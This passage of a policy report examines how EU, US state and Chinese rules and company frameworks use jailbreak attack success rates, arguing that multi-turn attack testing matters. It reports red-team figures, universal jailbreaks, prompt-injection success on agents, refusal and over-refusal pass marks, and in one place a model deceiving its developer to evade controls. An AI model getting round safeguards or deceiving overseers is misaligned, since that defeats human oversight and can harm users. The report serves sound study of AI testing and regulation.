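| Full model report (Code of Practice) | AI Office, normally by release |
| Summary of the model report (Code of Practice) | The public, but only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
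| Capabilities and limitations of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Companies that build products on the model |
| Level of robustness of a high-risk system (Article 13) | Customers, and often the public |
| Robustness metrics and test reports for a high-risk system (Annex IV) | Authorities and the bodies that certify such systems |

Article 53 entitles companies that build products on a general-purpose model to information about the model's capabilities and limitations, but the minimum list in Annex XII does not include adversarial test results. A shop that buys a model for its refund bot and wants to know how well it withstands attacks in long conversations would have to rely on what the developer publishes voluntarily or test the model itself.

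The public may learn more about high-risk systems, because providers of many systems in sensitive areas must upload the instructions for use to a public EU database, where anyone will be able to read what the provider has written about robustness.

Outside researchers can also publish test results. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including each model's version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator could use this access to run a multi-turn test and publish the attack success rate, even if the developer had kept its own figure private.

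### A ban that depends on safeguards

The Digital Omnibus also made the right to sell some AI systems depend directly on how well their safeguards resist misuse. From 2 December 2026, the Act is to ban AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems designed to generate such material, as well as other systems if generating it is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it.

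According to the recital explaining the ban, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must take account of foreseeable ways to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification. Continuing a conversation requires no technical modification, so a provider that had tested only single prompts would struggle to show that its conversational image generator had adequate safeguards.

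A low attack success rate would be natural evidence that the likelihood is low, but the law does not specify how low the rate must be or how many attempts the attacker gets. The word "reproducible" suggests that one success in thousands of attempts would not be enough to ban a system. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report, even if the system tested well before release. Red teams can test compliance on child sexual abuse material without breaching the ban where national law recognises their work as legitimate.

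### Enforcement so far

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

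The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Refusing a request for information or access can itself lead to a fine. For breaches of the ban on intimate images and child abuse material, the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

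The AI Office's power to evaluate models may matter more for multi-turn testing than the wording of the code. If a developer reported only single-turn results, the Office could ask why, or obtain access to the model and run its own multi-turn tests. It could do this without a rule that prescribed such tests, but it would need enough skilled staff.

The European Commission says the AI Office's first choice is to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The AI Office may use its formal powers where these talks are not enough. In the year before those powers took effect, it held such talks about how developers assess and reduce systemic risks, and it planned to continue or intensify them. Because the information developers submit is confidential, the AI Office could press a developer for better multi-turn tests without the public learning of it.

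## What United States law requires

State laws impose the most detailed duties in the United States. California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. None of the three laws mentions adversarial testing, an attack success rate or the length of a conversation. A separate California law on chatbots and children deals more with long conversations, but it does not clearly require anyone to test them.

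### The 2023 order

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the federal government when they were developing the most powerful models and to report the results of red-team tests on them. NIST's definition of AI red-teaming comes from this order. NIST was to write guidance on how to run the tests, and until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on certain dangers, including biological weapons and the discovery of software flaws.

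The order required companies only to disclose their test results, and only to the government. A company that had tested only with single prompts had no multi-turn results to report. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the state laws still use its threshold for the most powerful models, 10^26 computing operations in training.

### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the whole act.

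New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then rewrote it to follow California's law (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois adopted its own version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers will offer their models both in these states and elsewhere.

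| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Same as California |
| Published with each new model | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, and how far outsiders took part | Same | Same, in machine-readable form |
| Outside testing of the model | Not required | Not required | Not required |
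| Outside audit of compliance | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Mentions adversarial testing, a success rate or the number of turns | No | No | No |

The duties in the table apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model above the computing-power threshold and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The threshold is ten times the EU's. A capable model trained with less computing power than the threshold falls outside all three laws, even if it is easy to jailbreak.

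The laws are also limited to catastrophic risk, which is far more severe than refund fraud. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass harm, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

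A jailbreak that gets a model to help build a biological weapon is clearly relevant, unless the model only repeats public information. Jailbreaks for hacking are a harder case because a hacker who steers a model through a long conversation is arguably overseeing it, so the resulting attack may not meet the definition. If that reading is right, developers have less legal reason to test multi-turn hacking attacks than attacks in which the model acts alone.

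### How detailed a framework must be

Several of the ten subjects are relevant to jailbreaks. The framework must cover how the developer decides that a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, how it applies them, and how it reviews whether they are adequate before release. A developer can hardly know whether its safeguards are adequate unless somebody attacks them, so the law implicitly requires some adversarial testing, but it lets the developer choose the kind.

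Suppose one developer writes, "We test our safeguards against jailbreaks before release." Another writes that testers will hold 1,000 ten-turn conversations about weapons, and that it will not release the model if more than 1% of them get past its safeguards. Both have described their approach, but an outsider could check only the second commitment.

The second developer has also taken on more legal risk. All three states can penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If testers run only 600 conversations, or if 2% of attacks succeed and the company releases the model anyway, the violation is easy to prove. The first developer could run 20 single prompts and claim that it had complied. Making voluntary promises enforceable is valuable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

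*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. By that logic, a framework should contain at least enough detail for an official to tell whether the company has followed it. For jailbreak tests, this would mean stating the goals, the number of attempts, the maximum number of turns and the result that would delay a release.

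California has limited means of requiring this. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services make rules about which federal requirements can replace the state's own for reporting safety incidents, but gives it no general power to specify what a developer's framework must contain. The attorney general could sue over a framework so vague that it did not describe the developer's approach at all. A court would then have to decide how much detail the law requires, and the statute gives little guidance on that.

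New York is better placed because its act requires a description "in detail" and the office that will administer it, within the Department of Financial Services, can make rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could probably use this power to make developers publish single-turn and multi-turn results separately, without a new law.

An early version of New York's bill required developers to describe in detail how their testing procedure assessed whether a model could be misused. It also required enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed its own protocol. The act that takes effect in January contains neither requirement.

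### What the public will learn about tests

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. A summary could give the success rate in multi-turn tests and the number and length of the conversations, or only the conclusion that the safeguards worked. The laws also let a developer remove information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

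Illinois requires machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims". This format would make it easier to collect attack success rates from many developers, but the act does not specify which figures the summaries must contain. A developer could therefore write only "our safeguards performed well", which cannot be compared with another developer's result. The act gives no separate start date for the summaries, so developers apparently have to publish them from January 2027, a year before the framework is due.

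The laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, and this clause is more promising for multi-turn testing. Suppose a developer reports that only 2% of attacks on its weapons safeguards succeeded, but omits that this was a single-turn test and that 25% succeeded in its multi-turn test. The 2% figure is true, but the attorney general could argue that it misleads readers about how well the safeguards work. The laws accept as a defence that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but that would be hard to maintain if the developer's own red team had warned that multi-turn conversations were the main weakness.

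The red team might also report the omission. California and Illinois protect employees who work on the most serious safety risks when they tell the attorney general that the developer has broken the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. This protection matters because outsiders would rarely know that a second test existed. However, the ban on misleading statements could slightly discourage multi-turn testing, because a developer that never ran such a test would have less to hide.

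The duty to report safety incidents adds little. Under all three laws, a newly discovered jailbreak, even a universal one, is not an incident unless somebody uses it to cause catastrophic harm. It is also an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if this happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception is the closest any of the laws comes to mentioning adversarial tests, and it exempts the tests' findings from incident reports.

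### Auditors are not testers

All three laws require developers' frameworks to address the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but they do not clearly require a developer to hire any. The summary published with a new model must state to what extent outside evaluators took part, and a developer could state that none did.

Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly audit, which the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) says has no equivalent in California or New York. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 from SB 53 when they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

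The Illinois auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models, must not have a financial interest in the developer, and gets access to the unredacted documents. The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departures from the act's requirements, including the requirement to follow the framework. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

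But the audit examines the company's compliance, not the model's resistance to attack. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm that companies comply with "their own standards". An auditor should notice if a company's framework promises multi-turn tests and the company ran only single-turn ones. But if the framework promises only single-turn tests, the company can pass the audit even when an attack on its model succeeds on the third message. The auditor may recommend improvements in how the company ensures compliance, but the act doesn't require the auditor to run an attack. None of the three laws gives state agencies the power to obtain a model and evaluate it, as the EU's AI Office can.

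The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could count as a large developer, and a much smaller share of the leading developers' revenue. Developers may worry less about the fine than about a lawsuit, which would bring bad publicity and might reveal test results.

### Long conversations with children

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, in September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies liability.

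The law covers companion chatbots, which respond in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. The consultant Brinsa (2026) writes in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* that some general-purpose assistants may qualify, but customer-service tools such as the refund bot do not.

Several of its rules treat the length of a conversation as a risk in itself. Under the text CalMatters (2026) publishes, the default settings for a child must limit each session to one hour and total use to two hours a day. The chatbot must periodically remind the child during long interactions that it is an AI. Operators, the companies that offer the chatbots, must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering the child excessively.

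From 1 July 2027, an operator must carry out a risk assessment before it offers a new or substantially modified companion chatbot in California. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm and describe the method, including which public benchmarks it consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify relying on them alone. Every operator must then take reasonable measures to reduce the risks it found.

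The statute does not require these evaluations to use whole conversations. The word "multiturn" appears in it only once, in a rule about chatbots that remember earlier conversations with users aged 16 or over. Operators must have controls that keep this memory from weakening their safety measures, such as limits on multi-turn conversations. An operator could therefore arguably satisfy the letter of the law by testing its chatbot on a public set of single prompts and explaining why it thought this was enough.

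Brinsa argues that this would not work in practice, because a chatbot can foster dependence over a hundred exchanges without any one reply being obviously wrong. This is convincing for the rules on encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot and on disproportionate praise, since testers can't judge either without seeing more of the exchange. But one reply is enough to show that a chatbot claims to be conscious or offers a diagnosis.

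A test can easily miss even a fault that is visible in a single reply. Suppose a chatbot discourages a child from taking a break in one reply out of every 1,000. A test with 300 single prompts would miss the fault about three times out of four. A child who gets 60 replies in an hour has about a 6% chance of seeing such a reply, if the replies are independent. Over 30 days with two such hours a day, the chance is about 97%. If the chatbot does this only late in a long conversation, a single-turn test would miss it however many prompts it used.

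The share of realistic conversations in which the chatbot breaks a rule would measure this better than an attack success rate, because the child is usually not attacking the chatbot. Testers could calculate that share like a success rate per conversation, but they would need simulated children who behave like ordinary users, as well as some who try to get round the safeguards.

The law also requires an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's first release if that is later, and then every two years. The operator needs another audit before it releases a modification that its own assessment found would increase the risk to children. Operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The audit report must document the testing of whether the protective measures worked, so an auditor would see if the operator had used only single prompts. The statute does not require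 the auditor to repeat the tests or hold conversations with the chatbot. The attorney general receives a summary of the report and can request the full version for cause, while the public gets only a high-level summary.

Adam's Law could still have more influence on testing than the laws on catastrophic risk, because violations can cost more. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 1,000 children could cost $5 million, five times the maximum for a violation of SB 53. If a breach of the main safety rules causes a child actual harm, the child or a parent can also sue. An operator that had tested only single prompts would struggle to convince a court that its measures against emotional dependence were reasonable.

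### Federal testing and the dispute over state laws

The federal government also tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, but no power to stop a release. Government testers can use such access to run multi-turn attacks that a developer has not tried.

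In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. None of the three state laws requires this. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Others want to stop states from regulating AI. DC Journal reports that in 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a larger bill a provision restricting state AI laws, and that House Republicans later considered adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill but backed down. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE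 Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The argument for the order is that 50 different sets of rules would slow innovation and make compliance harder, especially for start-ups.

That argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because the three state laws are nearly identical and exempt small companies from most of their duties. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Illinois legislators passed their act almost unanimously despite a threat from Trump, and its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told reporters that "we're pretty independent", according to Fortune (2026).

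California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own act, but only if that law has equivalent requirements, including independent audits. If Congress overrode the state laws without setting equivalent requirements, developers could again decide for themselves whether to publish a framework and whether to follow it.

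## Numeric limits in China's standard and in companies' safety frameworks

China's national standard for generative AI sets pass marks for a model's answers, including a limit on over-refusal. xAI, which makes the Grok models, had a numeric limit for about ten months, then replaced it with an overall judgment. Other leading developers also publish attack success rates, but mostly rely on judgment to decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

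### China's pass marks

The Chinese standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. An English translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) gives its full title as "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which could include most public chatbots. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it, so companies that have to meet its pass marks helped to set them.

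The standard builds on SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), a technical document from early 2024. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, TC260-003 set the benchmark for the security assessment that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require. It also gave the authorities a reference for judging how safe a service was. The 2025 standard supports the same work, including filing, in which a provider registers its service with the authorities. The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the standard as recommended, not compulsory, but a provider that wants its filing to go smoothly has good reason to meet it.

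The standard describes three tests of a model's answers.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% safe |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

In the first test, an answer fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks. These include inciting people to overthrow the state, discrimination, breaches of privacy and, for sensitive services such as medical advice, unhelpful answers. The list does not name biological weapons or cyberattacks, the main focus of American and European rules for the most capable models, although some questions about them would fall under terrorism or illegal content.

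A model that refused every question would score 100% on the second test but fail the third. The third test's questions, which a model should answer, must cover China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects, so a provider can't pass by blocking every sensitive topic. Using both tests addresses the problem that a low attack success rate may only mean that a model is useless.

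Only the 90% pass mark is in the standard's main requirements. The other two are in an appendix of reference methods, and the main text requires only that a model refuse obviously extreme or harmful questions and answer all others. A provider could therefore argue for a different way of testing refusals. If it uses the appendix, missing any of the three marks makes the result non-compliant.

The 90% mark also applies to the model's own output, before any filtering. A provider whose model gives unsafe answers 10% of the time would pass, and its finished service might give far fewer because a filter blocks most of them.

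The refusal tests use rather small samples. With 300 questions, a model passes the second test if it answers no more than 15 that it should have refused. A model with a true refusal rate of 93% would pass by chance about one time in ten, and one with a rate of 96% would fail about one time in seven. The standard does not require a margin of error, and its method does not rule out drawing another sample after a failure.

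A bigger weakness is that providers build the question banks themselves. They must cover the listed risks and update the banks at least once a month, but they can choose easy or hard questions. Two services that both refuse 96% of questions may therefore differ greatly in safety. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. Its rules for building the banks do not require providers to keep training questions separate from test questions, so a model could score well because it was trained on the test questions.

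### Single questions and persistent users

In the Chinese tests, the tester draws individual questions at random, and a person or a program checks each answer. The method has no step for disguising a question, responding to a refusal or continuing the conversation. It is therefore a single-turn test of mostly undisguised requests, so the share of unsafe answers is not really an attack success rate.

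The standard also requires providers to monitor what users type in order to prevent injection and other adversarial attacks. The assessor checks this by reading the provider's documents and logs, and does not have to attack the model. A provider can therefore pass with a well-documented monitoring system that a skilled attacker would easily get past.

One rule does address persistence. A provider must announce that it will act, for example by suspending service, against users who enter illegal or harmful content many times in a row or a certain number of times in one day. The provider chooses the number. This would help against someone who repeats a forbidden request until it works, but it would do little against the customer with the 90-day-old coat, none of whose messages looked improper.

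The gap matters as much for Chinese models as for others. In Cisco's tests of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, multi-turn attacks succeeded almost seven times as often as single prompts, although Cisco did not use the standard's prompts.

There is little evidence on how the standard has changed models. CSET, which published the translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation document in May 2026, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Under the standard, providers are to set up a procedure for repeating their assessment after important updates, but they carry out that assessment themselves.

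### xAI's ceiling of 1 in 20

In August 2025, xAI (2025) published a risk management framework that requires a model to have "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" before release. The queries came from an internal set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. This limit is nearly the same as the one in China's second test, which allows a model to answer up to 5% of the questions it should refuse.

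The framework did not specify the number of questions, how many times the tester asked each one, or whether the test used whole conversations. As ailabwatch pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, it also did not specify whether the queries included jailbreaks. A modern model can easily meet a 5% limit on plain requests, but the same limit could be very hard to meet under determined attacks.

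xAI's own figures illustrate how much depends on this. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports how often the filter on users' messages failed to catch restricted questions. It missed 3% of those about biology, and 20% when the tester added a prompt injection to get round it. Without attacks, Grok 4.1 would have met the ceiling for biology even if the model had answered every question that reached it. With attacks, it would have met the ceiling only if the model itself had refused more than three quarters of the questions that got past the filter. The card does not give that combined figure.

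Readers also could not tell whether Grok 4 met the ceiling when xAI introduced it. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which has the same date as the framework, gives answer rates of 0% to 1%, with and without jailbreaks. But these rates come from thousands of requests about crime in general, in six languages, not from the biology and chemistry set. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticises xAI for not stating whether it had met its own limit, and calls such limits nearly meaningless because meeting them is weak evidence of safety.

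That criticism is a little too harsh, since a limit that a company has to report against is better than none. But 1 in 20 is a high rate for help with weapons, and the limit does not distinguish a model that always answers the same few restricted questions from one that occasionally answers any restricted question, which an attacker can exploit by asking again.

Another problem with companies setting their own limits is that they know their own results and can easily choose a number they will meet. The framework's second numeric limit, on dishonesty, is an example. xAI would release a model only if it lied on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. xAI's newest model, Grok 4, was already just under that limit, at 43%.

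xAI kept the 1-in-20 ceiling word for word in its framework of December 2025. In that version, xAI (2025) also stated that the framework complied with California's SB 53, which took effect two days later. Because the state can penalise a large developer that does not follow its own framework, the ceiling may then have become legally enforceable. If the attorney general had shown that xAI released a model with an answer rate of 8%, xAI would have had to argue about which questions and attacks counted.

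The xAI (2026) framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, no longer lists the ceiling among its conditions for release. The company now commits to releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. It decides by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", which can include attacks by human experts and the reliability of the tests. The new text uses the language of the EU's Code of Practice, which leaves each developer to define acceptable risk.

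An overall judgment lets xAI take account of a universal jailbreak that an average would hide, and disregard a good score from a poor test. But a court or a former employee could compare the old ceiling with a test result, and it is much harder to show that a company's overall judgment was wrong. The change may also reflect the incentive that California's law gives developers to promise less.

### How other frameworks define sufficient safeguards

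METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. State laws now oblige the largest developers to publish one. The versions that those four companies had in 2025 described sufficient safeguards in words:

- Anthropic's asked for red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently.
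- OpenAI's called for safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.
- Google DeepMind's relied on a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk was acceptable.
- Meta's called for measures that reduced the risk to a moderate level.

Anthropic's wording came closest to something a tester could measure. "Consistently" suggests that one lucky answer would not count as a failure, while a jailbreak that worked on most questions would. But testers would still have to decide how often a jailbreak must work and how long the attacker may search. The other three standards depend even more on the company's view of how likely and how serious the harm is. None of them would settle whether a 10% success rate in ten-turn conversations is too high.

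Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework promised to halt further scaling or deployment if a model approached certain dangerous capabilities before adequate safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company dropped this commitment. The original promise depended on a judgment about whether safeguards were adequate, not on an attack success rate.

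### The rates that developers publish

Developers publish many numbers when they release a model, but they rarely make the release depend on one. xAI's model cards, its equivalent of system cards, show how hard it can be to follow even one company's results over time. The table also uses xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). The ranges cover different versions of a model and different kinds of jailbreak. The AgentHarm benchmark measures how often a model carries out harmful tasks with software tools.

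| Model | Plain harmful requests answered | Requests answered with jailbreaks | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 0% | 0–1% | 14% |
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | 5–7% | 0–2% | 4–14% |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 0% | 0–2% | 30% |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 0.93% | 0.04–3.9% | Not reported |

Grok 4.1 answered more harmful requests without jailbreaks than with them, although jailbreaks are meant to make harmful answers more likely. A plausible explanation is that the jailbreaks were familiar. xAI had found that warning Grok 4 about jailbreaks in its instructions made it much more resistant to common ones, and a request that looks like a known attack may be easier to refuse than a politely worded one. A low rate of harmful answers with familiar jailbreaks does not show how well the model would resist new ones.

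Results also depend on whether the model is tested in chat or as an agent. Grok 4.20 refused almost all harmful requests in chat, but it complied with 30% of the harmful AgentHarm tasks, and 33% of prompt injections succeeded in another test with software tools. The model would have met a 5% limit as a chatbot but not as an agent. xAI's card for Grok 4.6 includes neither of these agent tests, so readers can't tell from it whether the newer model does better.

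For Grok 4.6, xAI reports three success rates for jailbreaks, with the production safeguards switched on:

- 0.04% for a collection of standard jailbreaks, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5
- 3.9% for the StrongREJECT benchmark, up from 1.5%
- 1.0% for long attacks over many turns, with no figure for Grok 4.5

Grok 4.6 is therefore about 18 times as resistant to jailbreaks as its predecessor by the first measure, but less than half as resistant by the second. A regulator with a limit of 2% would pass it on the first and third tests and fail it on the second. The multi-turn test and StrongREJECT use different requests and attacks, so the lower multi-turn rate doesn't show that conversation makes attacks weaker.

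xAI gives no sample sizes or margins of error beside these rates. A rate of 0.04% could mean 1 success in 2,500 attempts, and in that case the true rate could easily be as high as 0.2%. If it instead means 40 successes in 100,000, the estimate is far more precise. The collection of jailbreaks is also "continuously updated", which makes the test more realistic but means that later scores may not be comparable with earlier ones.

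xAI's average rate for Grok 4.5 is 0.73%, but an independent test by FAR.AI used random search to find dozens of universal jailbreaks for the same model. These results can both be true, because the average can be low even when a few methods work on most requests.

Biology tests show a similar contrast. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 refused 100% of the dangerous biology questions in an internal set. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* found that it was the only model tested that scored above 50% both at refusing dangerous requests and at answering routine ones. Since no other model did this, LatchBio's test was probably much harder for models in general than xAI's.

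### Whether any two rates are comparable

Rates from different developers' cards are rarely comparable. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without the additional safeguards in its products, while xAI tested Grok 4.6 with its production safeguards. OpenAI's multi-turn test also counts a single unsafe answer in ten attempts as a failure, while xAI reports the share of attacks that succeeded, so the same model could look much worse under OpenAI's method.

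Anthropic's single-turn and multi-turn results for Claude Mythos 5.1 cover harmful requests in general. Comparing them with xAI's jailbreak rates would confuse how a model responds to people who simply ask for something harmful with how well it withstands people who try to get round its safeguards.

Comparisons within one card are safer. The StrongREJECT scores for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 both come from xAI and presumably use the same method. Readers still need to know whether the judge or the scoring rules changed. For example, the dishonesty rate on xAI's honesty test is 1.90% in the Grok 4.6 card, against 43% for Grok 4 a year earlier. Part of that drop may come from a new scoring method, which no longer counts a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

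The Grok 4.6 card also includes one comparison between developers, on a set of cybersecurity requests called HackerBench. xAI ran its own and its rivals' models with each company's standard safeguards. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the requests it should have refused, Claude Opus 4.8 with 22.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%. None of the three refused any harmless requests, so over-refusal does not explain Grok's lower rate on this test.

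Because the requests and the scoring were the same for every model, these three rates are far more comparable than figures from separate cards. But xAI also uses HackerBench to check how well its own safeguards are calibrated, which gives Grok an advantage over models whose developers have never seen the test. Some requests are borderline, and developers may reasonably disagree about whether a model should refuse them. The comparison would be more convincing if an independent organisation ran it with requests that none of the developers had used.

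### Halting a release without a number

Two events in 2026 show that governments and companies can restrict leading models without relying on an attack success rate. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it, on national security grounds, to block all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic had to suspend access for every customer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the government reportedly acted after a warning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak for the model.

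If that account is right, one jailbreak was enough to take one of the world's most capable models off the market for a time, and a low average attack success rate would have been little defence. But a government that reacts to any single jailbreak could restrict almost every model, so it would need a way to distinguish serious jailbreaks from trivial ones.

The second event was Anthropic's own decision to pause the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company announced the pause on 30 November. According to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic must develop better internal systems to flag harmful activity before it ends the pause.

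That condition describes an improvement but gives no number. An outsider would need to know how much misuse the present filters miss, how much the new ones must catch, and how many harmless requests Anthropic is willing to block to check whether it has been met. Without those figures, Anthropic alone decides when its filters are good enough. It has a commercial reason to end the pause early, though it began the pause despite having a commercial reason not to.

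Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, whereas its release pause depends on what the filters can do. The decision to delay training also rests on judgment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January.

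The pause resembles the promise that Anthropic had dropped from its framework, because the company is again holding back models until its safeguards improve. But the pause is a reversible decision about the present situation, not a standing rule for whenever safeguards fall short. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's recent actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time.

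Amodei also wants governments to require such restraint. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports a proposal to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security improve to match. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. Such a law would need to define sufficient improvement in a way that both the developer and the tester could apply. Neither xAI's old ceiling nor Anthropic's current pause provides such a definition.

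## Ways to write the metric into a rule, and the case for mandatory multi-turn tests

Lawmakers can use an attack success rate in four main ways. They can make developers publish it, set a limit that models must meet, require a review after a poor result, or require a broader argument that the safeguards are good enough, with the rate as one piece of evidence. Each kind of rule can use single-turn tests, multi-turn tests or both, and a model with the same results can pass under one rule and fail under another.

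### Publishing the rates and the method

Conley and Chang propose that developers "publish ASR by strategy family on every model release", meaning a separate attack success rate for each of the five broad classes of multi-turn attack in their study. They also suggest that organisations buying AI either require vendors to disclose both single-turn and multi-turn rates or commission an independent multi-turn test before approving the purchase. Because turning on reasoning halved the multi-turn rate of Grok 4.1 Fast, they want developers to document how such settings affect safety too.

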